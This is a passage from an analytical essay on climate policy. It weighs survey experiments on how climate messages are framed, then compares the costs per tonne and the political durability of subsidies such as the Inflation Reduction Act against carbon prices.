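Another useful case would be a rule whose costs fall on a few rich companies and never reach household bills, and safety rules for AI developers come close to this. Such a rule should be hard to pass if organised industries are the main obstacle, but easier to pass than a carbon price if visible costs to the public matter more.

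## Experiments on how climate policy is framed

In survey experiments, researchers can change the argument for a climate policy and keep everything else the same, which rarely happens in real campaigns. Some communication scholars expected a new argument to make a large difference. Nisbet predicted in 2009 that reframing climate change "can generate the level of public engagement required for policy action" (quoted in McCright 2016), provided that trusted sources repeated the new message many times.

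### Changing the reasons or changing the policy

In the simpler kind of experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, but each person is randomly assigned a justification for it. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. A respondent might see two climate packages side by side. One requires utilities to use clean power, adds $10 a month to electricity bills and guarantees jobs to the unemployed. The other taxes carbon, adds $2 a month and has no job guarantee. She picks one, then sees another pair, with the features of every package chosen at random by a computer. From thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Suppose respondents chose packages with the job guarantee 54 percent of the time and packages without it 46 percent of the time. Because random assignment spread the other features evenly over both groups of packages, researchers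 can attribute the 8-point difference to the guarantee.

Those 8 points measure a preference between packages. Respondents had to choose one package even when they disliked both, so a package could be chosen in most of its pairings and still lose a referendum.

A conjoint experiment that varies a policy's contents tests changes to the policy itself, even when the results look like advice about messaging. The difference matters because campaigners can change their justification for a policy quickly and on their own, whereas adding a job guarantee requires legislators to vote for it and taxpayers to fund it. Researchers can also use the conjoint method to vary only the messages and keep the policy fixed.

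### Climate risk against jobs, community and health

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Each participant read a text that justified climate policy as a way to reduce climate risk, bring economic gains, strengthen the community or improve health. The researchers measured participants' support for government policy and their willingness to change their personal behaviour and to get involved as citizens.

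The choice of text made very little difference to any of the three, and no difference was statistically significant. A few of the estimated effects on policy support were fairly large among people who doubt that climate change is serious, the group that co-benefit arguments are supposed to work best on. But those effects were negative, and chance could explain them too.

Part of the study closely followed a 2012 experiment in which Paul Bain and colleagues reported that economic and community benefits could motivate climate sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath used very similar wording but did not get the same result.

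But their samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. If the 1,664 people had split evenly among the four texts and answered yes or no, the gap between any two groups of 416 would have had a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. This is only a rough guide, because the real experiments used more detailed scales and divided people differently, but an advantage of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

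Bernauer and McGrath think this result occurs mainly because people come to a survey "pre-treated". They have already heard many claims about climate policy from the news, politicians and friends, so one more paragraph adds little. They recommend that policymakers keep climate risk as the main justification, because scientists and governments have invested heavily in it and a change would use up scarce money and attention. Their recommendation rests on these drawbacks of switching, since the experiments give no reason to prefer any of the four justifications if all do equally well.

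A much larger study by Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They surveyed 6,196 people, mostly students, in 24 countries. Participants imagined their country after it had acted on climate change, and said whether it would be richer or poorer, cleaner or dirtier, and kinder or less kind than before. They also reported their willingness to vote for green politicians and to save energy at home, and decided how much of a $150 prize they would give to an environmental group if they won it.

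People who expected economic and scientific progress or a more caring society were more willing to act. Among those who accepted that climate change is real, each of these expectations predicted willingness to act about as well as thinking that climate change is important. The pattern was similar among 908 participants who doubted that climate change is real. Expecting less pollution and disease was the weakest predictor.

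But the 24-country study was a survey in which nobody received a message. Respondents who already want climate action may expect it to bring prosperity because they want it, in which case telling other people about prosperity would not make them want it. Bain and colleagues acknowledge that whether the beliefs cause the willingness still needs testing. Bernauer and McGrath assigned messages at random and found no effect, so the survey is weak evidence that co-benefit messages persuade.

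### Which messages people choose

Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, applied the conjoint method to messages. In October 2020 they surveyed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each message presented climate change as a threat or tackling it as an opportunity. It concerned the economy, the environment, health or migration, and described effects on the respondent, their community, their country or the world, either now, by 2030 or by 2050. There were therefore 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 96 possible messages. Each person saw five random pairs and chose from each the message that would make them more likely to support climate policies.

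The table shows whether respondents chose messages with a given feature more or less than half the time.

| Feature of the message | China | Germany | India | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity instead of threat | More | Less | No clear difference | More | More |
| Environment | More | More | More | More | More |
| Health | More | No clear difference | More | More | More |
| Economy | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
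| Migration | Less | Less | Less | Less | Less |

The economic message made no clear difference in any of the five countries, which is some evidence against the view that talking about jobs and industry builds support for climate policy. Dasandi and colleagues suggest that the message attracts some people but reminds others of the policy's cost. The one exception was among Americans who were not concerned about climate change, a quarter of the American sample, who favoured the economic and health messages and responded negatively to the environmental one. Arguments about jobs may therefore help persuade the people climate campaigners find hardest to reach, even if they make no clear difference on average.

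Respondents had to choose one message from every pair, so the results show only how the messages compared with each other. If health messages were chosen more than half the time, some other kind had to be chosen less than half the time. Suppose a threat message would raise a person's support by one point and an opportunity message would raise it by two. She would choose the opportunity message, and the threat message would count as a loss even though it also raised her support. Dasandi and colleagues describe the messages chosen less often as reducing support, but the choices can't show whether they did.

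The question also asked people to predict their own reactions. Dasandi and colleagues acknowledge that the answers show which message people think is effective, and that people don't usually see two messages side by side in ordinary life. They ran the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were thinking about health more than usual.

Researchers have tested health more than any other co-benefit. In *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, Chan, Koh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 studies, more than two-thirds of them conducted in the United States, with 183,486 participants in total. Health messages raised support for environmental policy in four of the five studies that compared them with no message or an unrelated one. They did better than ordinary environmental messages in six studies and no better in four. The six include the survey by Dasandi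 and colleagues, where the environmental message did well in all five countries and the health message in only four, so it may be fairer to count five studies instead of six. Health messages did better than economic ones in all four studies that compared the two.

Chan and colleagues conclude that health framing "consistently boosts" support for environmental policies. This is a generous reading of a six-to-four split, and their method probably favours that conclusion. They could not combine the results statistically, so they counted a small study as much as a large one. They also left out unpublished work, and Bernauer and McGrath suspect that many null results are never published. Only 8 of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of five quality standards. The others often fell short because the researchers had not reported how they randomised.

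The review found mixed evidence on whether health messages bridge party divisions. Six studies found that Democrats and Republicans responded alike, while two found that the message affected only Republicans. *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies*, a broader review, also found the evidence inconclusive on whether framing can overcome partisan divisions.

### Warnings of disaster

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) is the best-known experimental case against catastrophe framing. Many people believe that the world is basically just, orderly and stable. Feinberg and Willer argue that dire predictions about global warming threaten this belief, because innocent people would suffer, and that some listeners protect the belief by deciding that global warming is exaggerated. They then become less willing to do anything about it. Two experiments supported this explanation.

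In one experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, Feinberg and Willer asked 45 people online to unscramble sentences. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others on sentences that suggested the opposite. The exercise was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before the researchers measured how sceptical they were about climate change.

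This design tests the proposed mechanism, but it does not compare a dire message with a mild one, because the groups differed in the sentences they had unscrambled. The study is also very small, with 22 or 23 people in each group. At that size, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds roughly 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), and few messages in the larger experiments had effects close to that. When a small study finds a significant effect, it has usually overestimated that effect, so this study alone is not enough reason for campaigners to abandon warnings.

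Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested warnings on a much larger scale. They asked behavioural scientists to propose messages and exercises, selected eleven, and tried them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They then measured belief in climate change and support for nine climate policies, including carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also asked whether people would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

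To measure effort, the researchers offered participants a dull task in which they searched for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page a participant finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

One of the eleven treatments used gloomy messages to provoke negative emotions. Its results depended on what the researchers measured:

- Willingness to share the fact rose by 12.1 percentage points, the largest gain from any treatment.
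- Support for climate policy fell among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, although the gloomy messages did not lower support on average.
- People planted fewer trees than the control group did.

Participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. The treatments that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long the treatments took, five of them increased tree planting, but the gloomy messages still did not.

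The fall in policy support among doubters is more serious for campaigners, because doubters are the people they need to win over. It also matches what Feinberg and Willer predicted, in a far larger sample. But the treatment that raised policy support most, by 2.6 points on average, also asked people to think about the long-term future, by writing a letter to a member of a future generation. The letter worked at almost every level of belief, including among most sceptics, so appealing to concern for descendants does not have to alienate people who doubt the science. It may matter whether people become frightened or reason their own way to a conclusion, though a campaign cannot easily get millions of voters to write letters.

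Most participants accepted the catastrophe argument before they read anything. Their average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which analyses the tournament by political ideology, lists the statements behind that score, including one that action is "necessary to avoid a global catastrophe". A warning can do little to change the views of someone who already agrees with that. None of the eleven treatments promised jobs or cleaner air, so the tournament also cannot show whether warnings work better than co-benefits.

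Findings from one country can fail to hold in others. Three of the treatments told people what others do or think about climate change. According to *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, all three had reliably changed behaviour in American studies. Across the 63 countries, only one of them raised policy support, and none increased tree planting.

Chan and colleagues found two further hints that extreme warnings can fail. In a study of messages about species loss, readers saw less danger to their health when the same facts were presented in more catastrophic terms. And people shown the health benefits of climate policy generally rated the message as clearer and more helpful than people shown the harms of climate change. In the five-country survey, however, Germans chose messages about threats over messages about opportunities. Dasandi and colleagues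 suggest that German politicians and media have described climate change as a threat for so long that positive messages seem off topic. If so, people's reaction to a warning depends partly on what they are used to hearing.

### Adding jobs and wages to the policy

Researchers find larger changes in support more easily when they vary what people would get. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, ran a conjoint experiment on whole policy packages. Americans supported climate action more when the package also included affordable housing, a minimum wage of $15 an hour or a job guarantee.

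The respondents were choosing a package that included a job guarantee, so the result doesn't show that campaigners can build support for a carbon tax by predicting new jobs. Supporters of the Waxman-Markey carbon cap of 2009 predicted new jobs, but the bill didn't guarantee them.

Adding other programmes to a climate bill also adds opponents. Restaurant owners with no opinion on solar power may fight a climate bill that raises the minimum wage, and survey experiments don't measure the effect of that opposition. Build Back Better was the closest thing to these packages that Congress has considered, and Manchin blocked it. Combining policies can therefore raise public support for a bill that still fails in Congress.

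Stokes and Warshaw (2017), in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support in the United States*, asked Americans about legislation that would require utilities to get a share of their electricity from renewable sources. Respondents received different information about its effects on household bills, jobs and pollution, and about which parties' politicians supported it. All of this influenced support, and in many states the combination could determine whether the legislation had majority support.

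These features lie somewhere between framing and contents. If a climate law will create jobs, supporters can choose to mention it, which is framing. But if it will add $10 a month to the average electricity bill, they cannot honestly say $2, and opponents will mention the $10 anyway. To get the benefit of the lower figure, legislators would have to write a cheaper law or pay for it in some other way. Support from both parties is even harder to arrange, because it depends on politicians in the other party.

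Bain and colleagues reached a similar view from their survey of beliefs. They argue that governments should design climate policies to deliver co-benefits, and not only talk about them. Washington's carbon market, which pays for free bus travel, is an example of such a policy.

### When opponents answer

In almost all of these experiments, participants read the case for climate policy without any opposing argument. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, a review of research on American polarisation, describes how McCright and colleagues tested the effect of adding one. They used four arguments for action on climate change that researchers considered promising, based on economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship and public health, and set these against a message denying that humans cause climate change.

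The four arguments had little or no effect on what people believed about climate change. The denial message lowered belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, most strongly among conservatives. The experiment cannot show how much of a successful argument's effect remains after a reply, because none of the four was very successful. But it suggests that opponents can persuade people more easily than supporters can, as Douenne and Fabre's survey in France also did.

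Campaigners also face arguments other than denial. Opponents of Washington's 2018 carbon fee mostly talked about energy prices, and support for the fee may have fallen by about 20 points. No favourable message in the experiments described here raised policy support by nearly as much.

Campaigners need to know whether the better of two messages remains better after opponents have answered both. Suppose that 58 percent of people support a carbon price after reading about clean air and 54 percent after reading about disaster, and that opponents then warn about fuel prices. If support falls to 45 percent in both groups, the clean-air message has lost its advantage. If it falls to 50 percent in the clean-air group and 42 percent in the disaster group, the advantage has doubled. Researchers can test this with four groups, giving each message with and without the opponents' reply. Bernauer and McGrath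 called for experiments of this kind, and also for tests of messages in combination. Bain and colleagues mention evidence that arguments from climate risk and from co-benefits can cancel each other out when American conservatives hear both.

Campaigns also have to compete for attention, whereas survey participants read the text because it is part of the task. Participants usually answer a few minutes later, but a voter may see an advertisement in September and vote in November. One study in Chan and colleagues' review found that people spent longer on climate articles about health than on those about the economy or national security, but this difference shrank when the climate articles appeared among articles on other subjects.

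Experiments can also understate the effect of messages. If Americans have heard about green jobs for fifteen years, another paragraph on green jobs will do little, even if the repetition changed many minds. Nisbet's prediction was about repeated messages from trusted sources, and a single text from an unknown researcher does not test it. So the experiments give more reason to doubt that a last-minute change of slogan would work than to doubt that a decade of persuasion would.

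### From survey answers to votes in a legislature

Vlasceanu and colleagues' gain of 2.6 points is a change in average agreement on a scale, not the percentage of people who switched from no to yes. The average could rise that much without changing any votes if people who already supported carbon taxes came to support them more strongly.

If a message really did win over 3 percent of voters everywhere, though, it could decide a close ballot measure. Anderson and colleagues forecast that a carbon fee in Massachusetts would fall less than a point short of a majority, so 3 more points would be enough to pass it. Washington's 2018 carbon fee would have needed almost 7 more points to pass.

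In a legislature, the effect depends on how many members represent closely divided districts. If support for a bill ranged evenly from 30 to 70 percent across 100 districts, and legislators always followed the majority at home, a 3-point rise everywhere would change the majority in the 7 or 8 districts that started between 47 and 50 percent. That would have been useful in the House in 2009, where the carbon cap passed by only seven votes, but it would not have produced 60 votes in the Senate, where no version of the bill came close.

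Real legislators follow majorities much less closely than this. Vlasceanu and colleagues found average support for climate policies of 72 out of 100, though the true figure may be lower because their sample leaned on online panels and volunteers. They found clear majorities in every country, including the United States and France, yet Congress has never passed a carbon tax and France has frozen its own since 2018. If that much support was not enough, three more points are unlikely to change the outcome.

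Voters put more pressure on a legislator when they act on their opinions, but there is little experimental evidence that co-benefit messages make them do so. Chan and colleagues found four randomised trials that let people take a political action, such as following a link to a petition. Health messages made no difference in two of the trials, and in the other two, people who saw them were less likely to act than people who saw an ordinary climate message. Gloomy messages in the 63-country tournament did make people more willing to share information, which would fit Stokes's view that warnings helped prepare the way for the Inflation Reduction Act. This is thin support, however, because participants only said that they would share a fact about meat and dairy.

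In one experiment in Chan and colleagues' review, researchers sent climate messages to 335 members of the Canadian Parliament. They found no evidence that a message about health led to more Twitter posts in favour of climate action than a message about the environment. Posting is much less politically risky than voting, so if the choice of argument made no visible difference to what these members were willing to post, it would probably matter even less to how they voted on a carbon price.

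## Emissions cut and money spent: subsidies against carbon prices

Subsidies have been easier to pass than carbon prices, but economists generally expect them to cost more per tonne of carbon dioxide prevented. Forecasts for the Inflation Reduction Act support this view, although the size of the gap depends on whose costs we count.

### Paying people for what they would have done anyway

Suppose 100 people buy new electric cars and each receives a $7,500 tax credit. Sixty of them, whom economists call inframarginal recipients, would have bought an electric car without the credit. The other 40 would have bought petrol cars. Each of their electric cars prevents 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over its life, about what a typical American car emits in six and a half years. The government spends $750,000 to prevent 1,200 tonnes, or $625 a tonne.

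The cost per tonne depends heavily on the number of inframarginal buyers, those who would have bought an electric car anyway, which nobody can observe directly. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram (2023), in *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act*, estimated it using a detailed model of the American energy system. In their main forecast, electric cars make up 44 percent of new car sales in 2030 with the Act and 32 percent without it, so 73 percent of the buyers would have bought one anyway. If that share held among our 100 buyers, the public would pay $926 a tonne. The paper also reports an estimate by Cole and colleagues that 40 to 57 percent of the spending on car credits would go to such buyers, which would mean $417 to $581 a tonne. All these figures assume that people drive their electric cars as much as they would have driven petrol ones, but Californians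 drove theirs substantially less, at least until 2019.

A carbon tax could get the same 40 people to switch without paying the other 60. A credit of $7,500 for saving 30 tonnes works out at $250 a tonne, and a tax at that rate would add $7,500 to the petrol car's lifetime running costs. Buyers who fully counted future fuel costs would respond equally to the two policies, though short-sighted buyers might respond more to the credit. The tax would also add more than $2 to the price of a gallon of petrol.

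Unlike the credit, a tax also gives people who keep their petrol cars a reason to drive less. Subsidies for clean electricity can encourage people to use more power by making it cheaper. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram explain that paying clean plants $10 per megawatt-hour would cut emissions as much as charging fossil-fuel plants the same amount if people used the same amount of electricity at any price and every fossil-fuel plant polluted equally.

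*Should the Inflation Reduction Act End the Dream*, a Center on Global Energy Policy post by a long-time supporter of carbon pricing, puts the Act's credit for renewable power at about $26 to $32 per megawatt-hour. Because coal plants emit far more than gas plants, the credit has the same effect on relative prices as a carbon price of about $70 a tonne on gas but only $30 a tonne on coal. It therefore gives companies less incentive, per tonne, to replace coal than to replace gas.

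Finally, a carbon tax raises money, while the government must fund a subsidy from other sources. Other taxes discourage some work and investment, and Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram use an estimate from earlier research that this damage adds 40 percent to the cost.

### Fiscal cost and resource cost

The $625 a tonne in the example is a fiscal cost, the money that leaves the public budget. The resource cost is what society gives up to cut emissions, such as extra labour and materials, or the convenience of a car that suits its owner better. Economists call the $450,000 paid to the sixty inframarginal buyers a transfer, because it moves money from taxpayers to car buyers without using up resources.

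Part of the money paid to the other 40 is also a transfer. A buyer who would have switched for $1,000 loses only $1,000 worth of satisfaction by choosing the electric car, and so comes out $6,500 ahead. If the discounts the 40 buyers needed were spread evenly between zero and $7,500, the average would be $3,750.

| Where the $750,000 goes | Amount | Per tonne prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the 60 who would have bought anyway | $450,000 | $375 |
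| Transfer to the 40 beyond what they needed | $150,000 | $125 |
| Resource cost of the 40 switching | $150,000 | $125 |
| Total fiscal cost | $750,000 | $625 |

A critic who says the credit costs $625 a tonne and a supporter who says it costs $125 can therefore both be right. The larger number matters to a finance ministry with a fixed budget, while the smaller one is the right starting point for judging whether the emission cuts are worth what society gives up for them.

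Raising taxes to fund transfers does have a cost, however. If each dollar raised does 40 cents of damage elsewhere, raising $750,000 does $300,000 of damage, and the cost to society rises from $125 to $375 a tonne. Payments that look wasteful to an economist may still help the law keep its supporters, because the 60 buyers who did not need the credit have the same reason to defend it as the 40 who did.

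### Forecasts for the Act

*Emissions and energy impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from nine models. Six covered the whole American energy system and three covered only electricity. Each team ran its model with and without the Act's main provisions.

| Forecast | Without the Act | With the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | 25–31% lower | 33–40% lower |
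| Emissions in 2035, compared with 2005 | 27–35% lower | 43–48% lower |
| Electric share of new car sales, 2030 | 22–43% | 32–52% |
| Low-emission share of electricity, 2030 | 46–65% | 49–82% |

On average, the models projected that emissions in 2030 would be 37 percent below their 2005 level with the Act and 28 percent below without it. The Act would therefore lower 2030 emissions by about an eighth. The Act alone did not achieve the American target of halving emissions by 2030 in any model. About two-thirds of the reduction came from electricity.

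The estimated cost of preventing a tonne of emissions ranged from $27 to $102, with an average of $61. Economists compare such figures with the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm done by one more tonne, which recent research puts at about $200. By that standard the Act was worth its cost in every model, even before counting the health benefits of cleaner air. But some of these models had informed the debate in Congress before the Act passed. Most also largely left out practical obstacles such as slow permits and scarce materials, which could make the true reduction in emissions smaller.

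The cost to the budget was even harder to predict. The official estimate of about $390 billion over ten years included $271 billion in tax credits. Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram put the total at about $900 billion in their main forecast, and Goldman Sachs expected nearly $1.2 trillion. The official estimate could be so wrong because Congress had not capped most of the credits, so their cost would depend on how many people claimed them.

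The estimates differed most on clean vehicle credits. The official estimate was $14 billion, while Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram expected $390 billion. They calculated that if every electric car sold in 2030 qualified for the full credit, the official figure would mean that only 1 percent of new cars were electric. The official forecasters may have expected the Act's strict battery rules to exclude most cars. But in December 2022 the Treasury confirmed that companies leasing cars to drivers could claim up to $7,500 for each car without meeting those rules.

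The three scenarios that Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram tested show that a more expensive policy is not necessarily worse. Their model projected that, without the Act, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 would be 29 percent below the 2005 level.

| Scenario | Budget cost to 2031 | Emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | Cost per tonne in electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $365 billion | 28% lower | $124 |
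| Central | $902 billion | 35% lower | $83 |
| Higher | $1,190 billion | 40% lower | $63 |

The scenario that costs the government least also cuts emissions least, because high interest rates and equipment costs leave few companies able to use the credits. The most expensive scenario has the lowest cost per tonne, but it also includes new pollution standards for power plants, so not all of the extra cuts come from the extra spending.

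The costs per tonne in this table are closer to resource costs than to fiscal costs. For the central scenario, Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram divided the extra public and private spending on electricity up to 2050, about $780 billion, by the 9.4 billion tonnes of emissions it would prevent, which gives $83 a tonne. Adding the damage from raising taxes increases this to $116.

They then replaced the credits with a cap on power-plant emissions that produced the same cuts each year. Permits would cost $12 to $15 a tonne between 2030 and 2035. Comparing this with the $83 understates the cap's advantage, because the permit price reflects the most expensive tonne companies have to cut, while the $83 is an average. The cap would be cheaper mainly because it would encourage companies to replace coal with gas, which would supply 35 percent of electricity in 2030, compared with 20 percent under the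 Act. A much stricter cap would lose some of this advantage, since companies would have to replace the gas plants as well.

Although the Act would cost society more than the cap, it would make electricity cheaper. The wholesale price in 2030 would be $56 per megawatt-hour under the Act and $65 under the cap, because taxpayers would cover part of the cost of the subsidised power. A legislator choosing between them would have to defend either higher electricity bills or a larger federal deficit.

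Counting the wind farms and electric cars that appeared after 2022 cannot confirm these forecasts, because in the central forecast companies would have built over half of the new clean power capacity even without the Act. To measure the Act's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it by comparing regions, products or buyers that the credits affected differently. The forecasts also assumed that most credits would last until at least 2032. Congress repealed much of the Act in July 2025, so both the spending and the emission cuts will probably be smaller than forecast.

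### What carbon prices have achieved

Carbon prices have a longer record, so researchers can measure their effects instead of forecasting them. Jessica Green, the political scientist who helped develop the model of competing asset owners, reviewed 37 studies that measured them in *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021). She concluded that carbon prices generally cut emissions by 0 to 2 percent a year, and that carbon taxes did better than permit markets. The European Union's permit market cut emissions by 0 to 1.5 percent a year.

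Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 80 studies of 21 carbon prices. They converted the results to a common measure and found that emissions were on average 10.4 percent lower than they would have been without the price. The reduction was 13.1 percent for China's regional permit markets, 7.3 percent for the European market and 5.4 percent for British Columbia's carbon tax.

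Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues then checked whether weak research had inflated the average. Almost half the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding them barely changed it. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect, mattered more. When they kept only the results with enough data to detect an effect reliably, the average fell to 6.8 percent.

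Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues criticise Green for combining results without a formal method, but the two reviews disagree less than it seems, because Green's figures are annual rates while theirs compare emissions with what they would have been without the price. A country that cut emissions by an extra 1 percent a year would be 6.8 percent below its previous path after seven years. The reviews do disagree about taxes and permit markets, since Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found that the choice between them did not explain why some carbon prices worked better than others.

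The level of the price did not either, which is surprising if carbon pricing works as economists say. Countries may differ too much in other ways for the effect of the price to show. A low price can cut emissions quickly where companies have cheap alternatives, and a high price may do little where they have none. Few studies measure what happens when a government raises an existing price. The evidence also does not yet reflect the recent sharp rise in carbon prices, according to *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam.

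We can't conclude that subsidies work better than carbon prices by comparing the 6.8 percent cut from carbon prices with the cut of about an eighth that models predicted for the Inflation Reduction Act. The Act's figure is a forecast, and many of the carbon prices were low. They averaged about $20 a tonne in Europe and $18 in British Columbia during the periods studied. However, many of the prices covered only part of the economy, so they may have cut total emissions by less than 6.8 percent. The European market covers 38 percent of emissions, so if its 7.3 percent cut applies only to the companies in the market, it comes to less than 3 percent of the total.

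### Combining policies

Governments rarely use one climate policy at a time, so Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, started from the emissions and worked backwards to the policies. They searched the records of 41 countries for sudden large falls in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport, relative to similar countries, and found 69, averaging 19.4 percent. They then checked a database of about 1,500 policies for any that the government had introduced or tightened within two years of each fall, and found at least one for 63 of the 69 falls.

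Seventy percent of these cases involved two or more policies. Emissions from buildings, for example, fell by an average of 13 percent where governments used bans on fossil-fuel heating alone, and by about 32 percent where they combined the bans with other policies. Taxation, which here includes carbon taxes, fuel taxes and permit markets, was the exception. It did about as well alone as in combination, or better.

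In the electricity sectors of developed countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no case in which a subsidy alone came with a large fall in emissions. This seems to count against the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied on electricity subsidies for most of its cuts, but the evidence is limited. Only ten of the 69 falls found across all countries were in electricity. The method also misses small effects, such as a 3 percent cut, because a fall had to be at least 4.5 to 13 percent to count.

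When several policies overlap, timing alone also cannot show which one cut emissions. Emissions from British electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013. Earlier researchers attributed most of the fall to that price. But Britain had also subsidised renewable power, tightened air pollution standards and announced a phase-out of coal plants.

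The results differ in poorer countries, where Stechemesser and colleagues found that no large fall in electricity emissions followed a carbon or fuel price. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) attributes the weak results partly to prices that were too low. Stechemesser and colleagues suggest that these countries may still be at the first stage of policy sequencing, but warn that they found few cases in these countries.

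### The case for subsidies: cheaper technology

Supporters of subsidies argue that the cost per tonne leaves out the greatest benefit of subsidies, which is that companies learn by building. Each solar farm or battery factory makes the next one a little cheaper, but the company that pays for the first cannot charge its competitors for most of what they learn from it. Companies therefore build less than would be best for everyone, and a subsidy can correct this.

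The effect can reach other countries. Suppose the cost of a solar panel falls by 20 percent every time the total number ever made doubles. If American subsidies raised that total by 10 percent, panels would become about 3 percent cheaper everywhere, including in countries with no climate policy. For a new technology that few companies make, the same extra production might double the total and cut the cost by 20 percent.

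The forecasts for the Act count only American emissions. If cheaper technology prevented as many tonnes abroad as the credits prevented at home, the cost per tonne avoided in the electricity sector would fall from $83 to about $42. Nobody knows how large the foreign effect is, and Bistline, Blanford and colleagues mention it only as a possibility.

Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram examined the learning argument in a simplified model of the economy. Without learning, the best policy was a carbon tax with no clean-energy subsidy. With learning, there was a case for adding a subsidy, but a subsidy alone was better than a tax alone only if the learning effect was strong. A carbon price also leads companies to build more clean technology and learn from it, so this benefit is not unique to subsidies.

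The argument is strongest for new technologies such as carbon capture, and weaker for electric cars that most buyers would have chosen anyway. Some of the Act's rules may also have worked against it. Requiring American parts can raise costs, although Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram say that temporary protection sometimes helps a young industry grow large enough to compete. They also warn that European companies might press their governments to lower carbon prices to keep factories from moving to the United States. If European governments responded with their own subsidies instead, clean technology could become cheaper faster.

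### A price that cannot pass

The other defence of subsidies is political. The Center on Global Energy Policy post accepts that the Act may not be anyone's ideal, but argues that it was the policy that could win a majority in Congress. It also argues that once subsidies have made clean power cheap, a carbon price would reduce emissions by less, and obstacles such as a shortage of power lines matter more. It cites research from Princeton that building enough power lines could lower American emissions in 2030 by about 800 million tonnes.

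We can test the political argument by multiplying the emissions a policy would prevent by the chance that a legislature passes it and the chance that it is still in force years later. Bistline, Blanford and colleagues' results imply that the Act would prevent about 500 million tonnes in 2030, and we suppose that a carbon price would prevent the same amount. In the cases compared earlier, two of three spending packages passed and one of five attempts to introduce or raise a carbon price succeeded, so we use these fractions as rough chances of enactment. We also suppose that a carbon price has an 80 percent chance of surviving once passed and a subsidy only 40 percent.

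If we accept the estimate that each tonne emitted does $200 of harm, preventing a tonne through subsidies, at a cost of $83, yields a net gain of $117. Preventing it through permits, at a cost of $15, yields $185. Both costs come from the electricity sector, so these gains are only illustrative.

| Policy | Chance of passing | Chance of surviving | Expected cut in 2030 | Expected gain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
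| Subsidy | 67% | 40% | 133 million tonnes | $15.6 billion |
| Carbon price, average chance | 20% | 80% | 80 million tonnes | $14.8 billion |
| Carbon price, hostile legislature | 5% | 80% | 20 million tonnes | $3.7 billion |

With average chances of passing and surviving, the subsidy is expected to prevent two-thirds more emissions than the carbon price, but the two policies are almost equal once we count their costs. Including the economic damage from raising taxes would put the carbon price ahead. In a hostile legislature, the subsidy is far better. On these costs, the subsidy is better if it is at least 1.6 times as likely as the carbon price to pass and survive.

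The probabilities are little more than guesses, and the calculation assumes that a policy either survives in full or prevents no emissions. A wind farm keeps producing clean power after Congress repeals the credit that paid for it, so a repealed subsidy may still prevent some emissions. A carbon price that passes may be weaker than the one its supporters wanted. If the price in the second row prevented only half as many emissions, its expected gain would fall to $7.4 billion.

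A carbon price that cannot pass cuts no emissions, but this is a decisive reason to choose subsidies only where a carbon price has almost no chance of passing. That has been broadly true of Congress, but not of Washington State's legislature. The permit price that would match the Act's cuts in electricity emissions is at most $15 a tonne, no higher than the starting rate that Washington's voters twice rejected, so a low price does not by itself make the policy acceptable.

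## Which climate laws lasted

In July 2025, less than three years after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, Congress ended or shortened many of its largest tax credits. The Act's supporters had expected the credits to bring factories and jobs to Republican districts, whose members of Congress would then refuse to repeal them.

### The prediction

Ben Beachy, who joined the White House climate office in 2023, described the theory to The New Republic as a "virtuous cycle" of investment and votes. The theory required investment in Republican districts, and by May 2025 companies had announced $642 billion of clean-energy investment there, compared with $187 billion in Democratic districts.

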